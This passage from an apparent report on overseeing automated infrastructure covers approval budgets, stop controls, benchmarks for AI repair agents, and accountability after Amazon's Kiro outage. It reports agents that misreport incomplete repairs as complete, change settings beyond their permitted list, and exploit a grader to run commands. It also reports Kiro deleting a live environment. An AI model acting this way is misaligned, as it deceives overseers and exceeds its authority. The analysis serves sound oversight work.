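Only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked new orders once it was exceeded. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these grew at an even pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in less than one second. Software could also have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and stopped the router when they no longer matched. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under its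 rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

Bainbridge described how to divide the work between people and automation according to how much time a failure allows. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down. If a failure does its damage within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

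### The approval budget

Requiring a person to approve every action avoids the race against time, provided that waiting is safe. It works only if

requests × minutes per request ≤ reviewers × minutes each can spend reviewing

For example, reviewing 400 requests a day at three minutes each takes 20 hours. If a reviewer can do five hours of careful checking a day, the owners need four reviewers. With only one, each request gets 45 seconds. That reviewer may still approve all 400, and the records will show that a person approved each action.

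A daily total can also hide peaks. If half of the requests arrive within two hours, they bring ten hours of work, but four reviewers can do only eight hours of work in that time. The last requests wait at least another half hour. If the actions are urgent, the reviewers will be under pressure to approve them unread.

The owners can reduce the number of requests a person has to review by letting software approve those within agreed limits. If 360 of the 400 are routine, reviewing the other 40 takes two hours, and checking a random 5% of the routine ones takes another 54 minutes. One person can do both, but somebody has to decide carefully what counts as routine. Developers who supervise AI agents have the same limited time, often with far more requests.

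A reviewer who approves every request may have received only good ones, or may not be reading them. The owners could find out by adding deliberately bad requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. The owners should therefore use only a few test requests, tell reviewers that they exist, and identify each one afterwards.

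### Choosing between approval, supervision and limits

People can control an automated system by approving each action (in the loop), by watching it and stepping in (on the loop), or by setting limits in advance for software to enforce. Any of these methods can be formally in place without giving anyone control.

| Arrangement | When it gives people control | Signs that it does not |
|---|---|---|
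| Approving each action | Waiting is safe, and reviewers have the time and information to refuse | Approvals take seconds, or the action goes ahead if nobody answers |
| Watching and stepping in | The time budget works even on a bad night, and the stop control works | Serious harm comes before anyone could respond |
| Limits set beforehand | Software checks the limit just before acting, and the limit covers the total harm | The limit appears only in a document or on a screen |

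Limits are the only one of the three that can work within a second, but they protect only against harms that somebody foresaw. Knight capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. People can respond to a harm that nobody foresaw, if they have time. Most systems therefore need limits to prevent the fastest damage and a person to deal with whatever the limits miss.

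*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) suggests dividing authority by risk. AI could handle low-risk tasks alone, people would supervise medium-risk tasks, and they would make the final decision in high-risk ones. This is a sensible starting point for slow decisions such as medical diagnosis. It doesn't work for a circuit breaker on a power line, which takes a high-risk action before any person could approve it. People can make the final decision on such actions only in advance, when they set and test the rule that triggers them.

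The shop could use approval, supervision and automatic limits together. An engineer would approve large price changes, because customers lose little by waiting. An engineer would also supervise the scaling software, because it can waste money only slowly. The limit on removing failed servers would be automatic, because a cascade of failures can begin within a minute.

### Whether required oversight gives false assurance

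Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. The requirement then makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and the person assigned to oversee it may take the blame for its errors. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. His criticism also applies to legal duties to oversee AI systems.

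Knight's paperwork gave similar false assurance. In March 2012, its chief executive signed the annual certification that the SEC required for controls on market access. The text said only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error. Knight's reviews had looked at its existing controls and never considered whether SMARS itself could malfunction, as it did five months after the certification.

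One reply is that poor oversight should be improved, because without oversight nobody is in control. Liu and Xu argue that people must be able to understand a system's decisions and intervene effectively, and that responsibility becomes unclear if people give up control altogether. This position is closer to Green's than it seems, since he also rejects oversight that exists only on paper. Liu and Xu call their goal "meaningful human control", but they acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition and is hard to apply directly in law. An agency could therefore claim to have achieved it without proving much.

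Defenders of human oversight can also cite Nash's figures, which show people resolving incidents that automation could not. The figures are a good reason to keep skilled engineers on call, but they provide little evidence about routine approvals, which are a different job.

Green's argument may also apply less strongly to infrastructure. An official who overrules an algorithm's assessment of a person may never learn who was right, but an engineer who switches off a faulty repair program can often tell within minutes whether the service has improved. AWS's engineers could tell when they switched off automatic failover in October 2025. Infrastructure owners can therefore test their oversight, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for the results.

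### The evidence a reviewer should demand

The owners should be able to show when somebody last used the stop control on the live system, who used it and how long it took. An unused control may fail because a password has expired or a program restarts whatever the engineer stops. The person on duty must also be allowed to use the control without getting a manager's approval first. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs a trading firm $200,000, and a fault costs $10 million a minute. Stopping a minute earlier is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 2%. Staff won't act on such a low probability if they expect to be punished for a false alarm.

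The reviewer should then ask what state the system will be in after it stops. When a trading router stops, some of its orders may still be waiting in the market, and the firm may own shares it did not want. The owners need a way to cancel those orders and list the holdings. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its crew needs a stable condition to return it to.

Stopping the shop's scaling software leaves the website running with the same number of servers, which is safe only for a while. If twelve servers are handling 1,080 requests a second and demand grows by 20 every minute, they reach their capacity of 1,200 after six minutes. An engineer has to start adding servers by hand before then.

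The engineers therefore need to practise manual operation. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator where that isn't practical. If the shop has five engineers and needs two takeovers a year, each engineer gets a real one only every two and a half years. An hour of practice a month for each engineer would take 60 hours a year. Timing the drills would also give more reliable figures for the time budget than the engineers' own estimates.

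In some drills, the trainer should introduce a fault without telling the engineer what it is. Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has imagined, so training should also teach general ways of investigating a problem. Written procedures can't cover every case either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

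People can't take over some jobs at full scale, such as T-Mobile's antenna adjustments during the January storm. Engineers at such a company should practise running a simpler service, for instance with every antenna at a safe fixed setting, and the owners should know how many customers that service can support.

Finally, the reviewer should check that staff can explain the system. Hindustan Times describes a growing concern about "comprehension debt", which builds up when a system changes faster than its engineers can understand it, especially if AI writes much of the code. The article's warnings come mainly from technology executives, and Microsoft has not blamed AI-written code for its November 2026 outage. But the article does report a sign of poor understanding during that outage, when Microsoft announced that it had "fully resolved" the problem hours before it had. Old code written by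 people can cause the same difficulty, as it did at Knight, where Power Peg had been out of use for nine years.

To test this, the reviewer can pick five recent automatic actions from the logs and ask the engineer on duty what triggered each one, why the software chose it, and what would have happened without it. The engineer should also predict what the software will do in a new situation, such as losing a database copy during a sale, and then check the prediction on a test system. A correct prediction is better evidence of understanding than an explanation, because people can often explain something plausibly after it has happened. If only one engineer can make such predictions, the owners should train a second before the first goes on holiday.

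## Judging AI agents that diagnose and repair systems

Cloud companies now sell AI agents that do some of the work engineers do after an alarm. Each agent is a program built around a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The agent reads the alarm and runs a command, such as one that lists the last hour's errors. It uses the output to choose the next command, and continues until it reports that it has finished.

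A fixed repair rule handles only the faults its author foresaw. The shop's rule replaces the server that fails every night, but it will never find the error in the shop's code. An agent might read the logs, notice that the crashes began after Tuesday's update, and correct the code. In their accounting system example, Kephart and Chess left that job to a human developer.

The drawback is that nobody can list beforehand every sequence of actions the agent might take. If it can use 20 commands and a repair takes five of them, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible sequences, not counting the choice of settings. It may also handle the same fault differently next time. The reviewer can still record in the inventory what the agent's permissions allow, but not which of those actions it will take.

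An agent's diagnosis can also be well written and wrong. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 simulated failures, including a disk that sometimes failed to return data. Two of the agents tried this problem three times each, and every time they blamed the application's code and never suggested checking the disk. An engineer who reads a confident explanation of a code fault may not think to check the disk either.

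Designers can keep fixed rules for emergencies and use a language model for slower decisions. *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design for a website. If the site takes 900 milliseconds to respond and the limit is 750, a fixed rule immediately simplifies the pages. Once the site is stable, the language model looks up similar episodes, proposes adding a server, and tests the proposal in a simulation. A separate program rejects any plan that breaks a fixed limit, such as a maximum of three servers. Pandey and colleagues have tried this on only two research systems, and the simulation can mislead the model if it predicts the website's behaviour badly.

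### One repair from alert to verified fix

AWS has published a walk-through in which two agents share a repair. DevOps Agent investigates, and Kiro, a coding agent whose role in an earlier outage Amazon disputes, writes the correction. Applied to the shop's nightly crashes, the process would look like this:

1. Alert. Ordinary monitoring software raises an alarm because it has counted too many replaced servers.
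2. The agent reads. DevOps Agent collects measurements, logs and the history of updates, and finds that the crashes began after Tuesday's version.
3. The agent proposes. It writes a diagnosis and a plan. The new search page loads the whole catalogue into memory, so the plan is to load one page of results at a time.
4. The agent acts on a copy. Kiro edits a separate copy of the code while customers continue to use the old version.
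5. Software checks the edit. A fixed program counts the changed files, looks for changes to protected ones, and tests for basic errors in the code.
6. A person decides. A developer reads the change and the agent's stated reason, then approves or rejects it.
7. Ordinary software installs the approved change.
8. The owners verify the repair. An outside test places an order, and the engineers confirm that no server runs out of memory that night.

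AWS's walk-through ends with the installation, so the last step is an addition to it. Without that step, the owners would know only that someone had approved a plausible fix.

Kiro's written instructions limit it to three files, forbid new files, new dependencies and deletions, and tell it to change nothing if the plan is ambiguous. AWS says the checking program enforces the limit on files and protects certain ones, but mentions no separate check for the other instructions, so those may depend on the language model obeying them. Kiro can also run shell commands without asking, and these can do almost anything its account allows. A reviewer should ask which limits are enforced by a program other than the language model.

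AWS reports that customers and partners who tried its DevOps Agent before release had up to 75% shorter repair times, 80% faster investigations and 94% accuracy in finding the cause. AWS does not explain in its walk-through how many incidents these figures cover, who decided whether a diagnosis was correct, or what the typical customer achieved.

### What the benchmarks test

Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In some, the agent gets recorded data from a failure and has to find the cause. In others, the agent investigates a fault that was deliberately put into a running test system and tries to repair it. A running test system is more realistic than recorded data, but it has no real customers.

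Two early examples of the second kind are AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, and ITBench, from IBM. According to *RIVA* (2026), AIOpsLab covers detecting, locating, explaining and repairing faults, but only 13 of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks require a repair, according to *AOI* (2026). ITBench counts a repair as successful when the alert clears. Clark et al. point out that a program could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems just by restarting components until the alert cleared, without fixing the fault.

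Strong agents now do well on many of these older problems. In Clark and colleagues' tests on 34 problems from the two benchmarks, the best agent repaired 83.3% but both diagnosed and repaired only 63.7%.

The 2026 successors are harder in different ways. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) uses recorded data but also checks whether the agent gathered enough evidence for its answer. *InfraBench* (2026) covers installing and moving systems as well as recovering them. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about 60 overlapping faults in an hour. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) keeps sending traffic after the agent reports that it is done. It then restarts the repaired component or triggers the fault again, and fails any repair that damages protected data or goes beyond the permitted changes.

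| Benchmark | Setting | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| *Cloud-OpsBench*, March 2026 | Recorded data | Correct cause in 78% of cases for one application and 68% for another |
| *SREGym*, May 2026 | Running test system, 90 failures | Correct diagnosis and repair in 60.7% of attempts |
| *InfraBench*, August 2026 | Running test system, 12 tasks | Perfect result in 77.8% of attempts |
| *SRE-Marathon*, September 2026 | Running test system, about 60 overlapping faults | 41.3 points out of 100 |
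| *Incident-Arena*, October 2026 | Running test system, 20 tasks | Lasting and safe repair in 64.3% of attempts |

The results are not directly comparable, because the tasks, scoring and models differ. Clark and his co-authors tested models from early 2026, while Fu and colleagues tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the best result. ITBench-AA, a newer version of IBM's own benchmark, uses recorded data and tests only diagnosis. Leading models scored below 50% on it, according to the announcement that Fu and colleagues cite.

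### Finding the cause and making the repair

*SREGym* scores diagnosis and repair separately. The agent with the best combined result was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For every 100 failures, it did roughly this:

| | Repaired | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 61 | 12 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 15 | 12 |

About one successful repair in five therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agents recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause. That may only hide the fault until it returns, like the shop's nightly server replacement. In other cases the first repair failed and the agents revised their diagnosis, which is fine for an owner. An owner who counts only restored services cannot tell these cases apart.

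A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good repair. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. A correct diagnosis may also be a lucky guess. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting enough evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases for one application and 29.4% for the other. The engineer approving a repair should therefore see the evidence as well as the diagnosis.

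Agents do worst on the faults that people also find hardest. Clark's team included metastable failures, which are overloads that continue after their cause is gone. The agents usually found the badly chosen setting that made programs retry too often, but none also identified the shortage of processing capacity that interacted with it. Claude Code's combined success rate was 60.8% on the older problems but 28.2% on 13 problems with unfamiliar kinds of failure. It rose to 48.7% on the same 13 problems when the researchers added unrelated disturbances. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few problems, but the other agents also did much worse on the unfamiliar failures.

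### Knowing when the repair is finished

In *Incident-Arena*, the agents carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 attempts, but only 59% of these passed. In 340 of the failed attempts, the agent made the right changes but stopped before the service recovered. Sometimes a queue was still emptying, but more often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent had not cleaned up. In another 329, the agent failed a safety check, for example by setting a limit correctly and then raising it too far.

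Incomplete repairs are even harder to notice. On tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the repair in 595 attempts and reported 549 of those as complete. An owner should therefore not treat an agent's report of success as verification.

Giving the model more time to reason, from the lowest setting to the highest, raised the success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the cost per attempt more than doubled. Waiting longer after the repair did not help by itself, because many agents used the time to change something else. Agents that finished within two minutes of the last correct step passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. Owners could instead use a separate program to block further changes by the agent for, say, 15 minutes after a repair and close the incident only if the service stays healthy.

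Agents have more trouble when several faults occur at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, about six faults were active at a time, and each lasted between four and twelve minutes. A third of the points were for linking alerts to a fault, a third for locating it and a third for repairing it in time. An agent that linked all the alerts and located every fault but repaired none would score 66.7, so the best score of 41.3 is low even for diagnosis. Tian and colleagues report that agents almost never completed a repair before the fault ended. They designed the schedule to be harsher than an ordinary hour, and some engineers might struggle with it too.

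Fu and colleagues cite one comparison with people, a database repair benchmark on which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. The gap may be smaller with newer models or other kinds of systems.

Retrying can make an agent look more reliable than it is. In *InfraBench*, the leading combination of model and software achieved a perfect result in 28 of 36 attempts (78%). With the best of three attempts counted for each task, it succeeded on 10 of 12 tasks (83%). The test system is reset after each attempt, but in a real shop's system, a failed first attempt might already have deleted customer orders.

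Benchmarks could understate what an agent can do in a real company, where it might have months of records about the system. But they could also overstate it, because they usually leave out false alarms. Of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, only two include cases in which the right response is to change nothing. An agent that always finds something to repair could score well on the other 11 and still do harm whenever a healthy system raises an alarm.

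### Agents that keep their own repairs

Some agents write rules for themselves after a failure and follow them on later tasks. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested a way to control which rules an agent keeps. The agent proposes a rule in ordinary language, and a separate program, the harness, accepts or rejects it. Where possible, the harness applies the new rule and reruns up to three earlier failures and up to two cases that include something the agent had done well. It keeps the rule if the score for the original problem rises by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no other measured score falls by that much.

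The agents did app tasks, command-line work and customer service, but did not run live infrastructure. They proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness rejected 1,062. It had rerun old cases for 383 of the rejected rules, and 211 of those (55%) had fixed the original problem but made something else worse. A check on the original problem alone would have accepted all 211. The harness probably missed other harmful rules, because it tested each rule against so few cases.

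This checking made the agents roughly 1.7 to 7 times slower, mainly because they waited for an evaluation after every turn. Total spending rose by 72%. Average scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the gains were clearly larger than chance could explain. The researchers did not test agents that had all the same rules but no checking, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the checking.

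Approving the rules one by one did not ensure that the whole set helped the agent. In one comparison, the agent with rules began with a small advantage over the same agent without them. As its collection grew from an average of 13 rules to 70, the advantage shrank steadily and became a small disadvantage, even though every rule had passed its test. The rules may have conflicted, or the agent may have had trouble using so much text, but the data do not show which. The harness also retested the full set, but only on stored cases, and it checked for large drops in single cases, while the decline was small and spread over many tasks. Most of the other collections for which Tayebati and colleagues give such figures showed no clear decline, so adding rules does not always have this effect.

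Any system that keeps the repairs it makes runs this risk, even if it doesn't use a language model. Suppose the shop keeps one rule that restarts a server when its memory is 80% full, and later adds another that speeds up pages by storing more of them in memory. Each rule works well alone, but together they could restart every server during a sale. Small harms can also add up. If the shop accepts any repair that slows its pages by less than 5% compared with the day before, 20 repairs that each slow them by 3% will make the pages about 80% slower.

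The owners can limit this by giving each rule an expiry date and deleting it when engineers correct the underlying fault. They should also regularly test the full set of rules on a fixed collection of ordinary tasks and compare the results with those of a system without added rules. If the plain system does better, they can remove all the added rules and restore only those that prove useful. This takes computing time, and some old faults may briefly return.

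### How developers supervise agents

A person who approves an agent's changes may not examine them closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at work. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work, and most relied on reviewing the result. Some said they had to reread all the code after each correction because the agent might have changed something else.

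To save time, developers used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves. One developer released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier.

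Each shortcut can fail during a repair. An agent may depart from its plan, and an alert may stop while the fault remains, as in ITBench. An engineer who skims would probably miss a limit that is slightly too high. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is most dangerous during an unusual outage, because the engineer on call then has the least knowledge to judge it by.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Most gave their agents small tasks, which may explain why they seldom watched them work. Newer agents can work for much longer, and people may supervise them differently. But these developers were experienced, well equipped and not usually working during an outage. A tired engineer at night may well take more shortcuts than they did.

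### Choices and their costs

Owners can give an agent authority in stages. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends increasing an agent's authority only after tests at the new level show that it restores the service with acceptable side effects. Good results in diagnosis would therefore not justify letting an agent make repairs.

The most cautious choice is to give the agent read-only access. In *SREGym*, Claude Code took about five minutes on average to submit a diagnosis, which could save an engineer much of the time needed to understand a failure. The engineer still has to make the repair, and a wrong diagnosis could mislead them. Read-only access also has risks, because logs can contain passwords and customers' details.

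If the agent may make changes, the owners can require approval for irreversible ones, such as deleting data or promoting a database copy that lacks recent orders. Other changes can go ahead with an automatic way to reverse them. Clark and colleagues attribute the high repair rate of one agent, Stratus, to its ability to undo an attempt and try again. Approval takes time during an outage, and it gives little protection if nobody has time to read the requests. A separate program should decide which actions need approval, since the agent might misjudge what is reversible.

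The agent should have its own account, with only the permissions its job requires. If it borrows an engineer's account, it can do everything the engineer can, and no one can tell from the logs which of them acted. In *Incident-Arena*, agents changed a setting outside the permitted list in 448 of the 1,948 failed attempts. In an earlier version of one task, an agent used a flaw in the test system to run commands on the machine that graded it, so the owners also have to test whether the limits hold. With narrow permissions, the agent may find the right repair but be unable to make it, so a person needs to be available to take over the problem.

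A trial on a copy of the system can reveal a bad repair before customers notice it. The shop could run the corrected search page on one spare server with recorded traffic and measure how much memory it uses. Copies cost money and take time to prepare, and a small one will miss faults that appear only under full load. Microsoft's load tests missed such a fault before the outage of November 2026. The copy also needs separate passwords and databases, or the trial could change real orders.

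The owners need a record of every command the agent ran and what changed as a result, as well as the agent's stated reasons. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time, and always sounded confident. The owners should keep the record where the agent can't alter it, and somebody has to monitor it for activity outside the agent's task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

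Attempts in *Incident-Arena* averaged 68 steps each, so reading the complete record of one would take 34 minutes at half a minute per step. The owners could use software to pick out every command that changed something and have an engineer read those in full, along with a few complete records chosen at random each week.

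## Settling who answers for the system's actions

A complete log of an agent's commands shows what the agent did, but people can still disagree about who should answer for it. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, an AWS service for tracking cloud spending, stopped working in a region of mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and Amazon blamed a user.

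The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let the tool, Kiro, make some changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. The interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Employees also described another incident, involving Amazon Q Developer.

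Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account) and that the same thing could happen with any tool or manual change. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. It called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so part of the dispute was about which division it belonged to.

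### One chain of events

Both accounts of the December outage can be true. In its published reply, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment, and a role with too many permissions would explain how it was able to. The two accounts start from different decisions in the same chain:

| Decision | Who made it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent its user's permissions | AWS, according to the Financial Times | Which manager accepted the risk |
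| Give the role broad permissions | Somebody at AWS | Who it was, and whether the engineer knew |
| Let the change proceed without a second approval | Whoever set AWS's procedures | Whether this was an exception or a gap |
| Give Kiro the task | The engineers | Whether they approved the deletion itself |
| Delete the environment | Kiro | What led it to choose this |
| Prepare a way to restore the service | Probably the team that ran it | Why the interruption lasted 13 hours |

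People made every decision except possibly the deletion. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before each action unless the user changes the setting. "User error" is a fair description of the deletion step if an engineer read the request and agreed to it, but if the engineer had turned the requests off, the error came earlier.

Amazon is right that the permissions would have let any tool cause the outage, but it doesn't account for how often engineers and AI agents would each make such a mistake. Suppose a company has 100 roles with permission to delete too much, each used for 50 changes a year. If engineers wrongly delete something once in 100,000 changes, the company can expect one such outage every 20 years. If agents make the changes instead and wrongly delete something once in 1,000, it can expect five a year from the same roles. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen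 no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither side gave any rates.

After the outage, AWS began requiring a colleague's approval for access to live systems. The Decoder says this fits poorly with the claim that the problem was only a user's error. The new rule suggests that AWS could have prevented the outage, whatever the engineer did. It doesn't show that the AI was at fault, since a colleague's review can also catch a person's mistake.

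The same argument came up in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, connects the trouble with inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid a fact. Amazon's explanation went further than the one for December, though, because the company admitted that its systems had let a user's error do more damage than it should have.

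### Explaining, taking blame and paying

"Who is responsible?" can mean who must explain what happened, who deserves blame, or who must pay compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that asking only about compensation leaves out much of what matters, including whether anyone has to explain what happened.

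The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator, a court or a group of customers. The actor has to explain its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose a penalty. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

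The Kiro case has at least two forums. Amazon reviews incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error, in which managers can question the engineers. That review may have been thorough, but customers can't question anyone in it. The explanation they could read was a reply to a newspaper, which did not cover why the service was down for so long. The forums also differ in what people answer for. An engineer might answer for one badly chosen task, while the company would have to answer for letting agents work with so many permissions.

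### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability that computers create. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, reconsidered them for machine learning in 2022. All four apply to self-managing systems.

She called the first "many hands". Several teams within a company, outside suppliers and hardware makers may all contribute to a failure, and the person who acted just before it may not have made the important decision. In the Kiro case, that person was the engineer who gave the agent its task, but someone else may have set up the role, and others designed Kiro. Cooper and colleagues add that a machine-learning system often contains a model trained elsewhere, which also has many makers. They regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. The table above supports them, since AWS could fill in most of its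 last column from its own records.

Another barrier to accountability is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, like natural hazards. Statistical systems make this excuse more convincing because some errors are certain. At the 94% accuracy that AWS reports for its DevOps Agent, a company with 400 incidents a year should expect 24 wrong diagnoses. Nobody can predict which 24, but whoever adopts the agent knows to expect them and can be asked how the company planned to catch them. As tools improve, fewer bugs count as unavoidable. Race conditions, for example, are harder to excuse now that model checkers can find them.

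People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, because the bullet plays a part in the death but has no intentions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists Kiro and AWS among the alleged developers and deployers of the system that harmed customers, and an automatic classifier gave "AI" as the main cause. Amazon has a stronger case than some of its critics when it says the AI was not to blame, since Kiro can't explain itself to a customer or pay for the damage. But Amazon's position doesn't settle which people were to blame.

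The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which a company sells software under licence terms that disclaim responsibility for what the software does. AWS owned both the agent, Kiro, and the service it damaged. An online shop that used Kiro on its own database would find it harder to settle who was responsible, because it would have to look for the answer in its contract.

### Whether a responsibility gap exists

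In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that nobody is to blame for what some machines do. He starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among different actions. An ordinary machine comes with a manual describing how it will behave. If it behaves that way, its operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is.

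Matthias argues that traditional ideas of responsibility can't settle who is to blame for the actions of a machine that learns while it works. In one of his examples, lifts that adjust to the traffic in an office tower leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. The building's manager did not choose it either. The lifts learn by trial and error, so they can't improve without making mistakes. Matthias concludes that blaming either of them would be unjust. Nearly two decades later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

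One weakness in his argument is that people can control a result without predicting the behaviour that leads to it. The manufacturer could add a fixed rule that any call older than five minutes goes to the front of the queue. The lifts could then learn freely, and the executive would still get to her meeting. Kiro's choice may have surprised the engineers, but anyone who gives an agent permission to delete an environment can foresee that it might do so. The Decoder reported that a senior AWS employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

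Matthias also distinguishes too sharply between learning machines and fixed programs. He writes that errors in a conventional program can always be traced to the programmer and corrected. Conventional code caused the AWS outage of October 2025, and engineers could identify the fault afterwards, as he would expect. But the code had drifted from its design over several years, so it would be difficult to find one programmer with enough control to deserve the blame.

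Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, disputes the idea of a gap more directly. A machine that nobody can control still depends on people to fund, build, permit and use it. Deciding to accept such a machine does not require them to accept that nobody will answer for it. Societies already hold people responsible for things outside their control. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes even if it took every precaution. Johnson also cites the view that answering for dangerous products is part of an engineer's profession.

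She is right on the main point, as the Kiro table shows. Somebody chose to deploy the agent, somebody set its limits, and somebody maintained the service. But her argument doesn't settle which of them should answer, and if no one decides beforehand, the problem of many hands remains. Strict liability can get an injured person compensation, but a company may pay without ever explaining what went wrong.

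### When the operator takes the blame

If a company assigns responsibility only after a failure, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

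Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened as designed but failed to close, so water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

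Less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, which Elish does not deny. But the control room did not directly show the water level, which they needed to know, and the gauge they used instead misled them. The clogging had gone on for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. A presidential commission recommended better control rooms, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures.

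Whether the AWS engineer was in a crumple zone depends on facts that Amazon has not published. An engineer who knew about the broad permissions, turned off Kiro's requests for authorisation and left it unsupervised on a live system would have had considerable control. One who had inherited the role from a colleague and believed the role didn't permit deletions would have had much less. "User error" can describe both cases, and even a mistake by the person who configured the role, who may never have used Kiro.

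Elish's argument shouldn't excuse every operator, because people who expect no blame may take less care. A reasonable test is to ask what each person knew, what they could have done, and whether they had the authority to do it. By this test, whoever approved Optus's call centre script bears more responsibility than the staff who followed it.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The law can decide some of these questions in advance. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The inference requirement is important because the Act's introductory text excludes systems that carry out operations automatically under "rules defined solely by natural persons".

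Much of the automation in the online shop may therefore fall outside the Act. Its health check follows a rule that an engineer wrote, and its scaling software divides the number of requests by 90. If the shop replaced that formula with a model trained to forecast demand, the scaling software would probably count as an AI system. A repair agent built around a language model would certainly count as one. Planning software is harder to classify, because the Act also covers some programs that reason from knowledge people have encoded. AWS's DNS software and Azure's repair controllers seem to have followed fixed rules, so two of the largest failures described earlier might not have involved an AI system.

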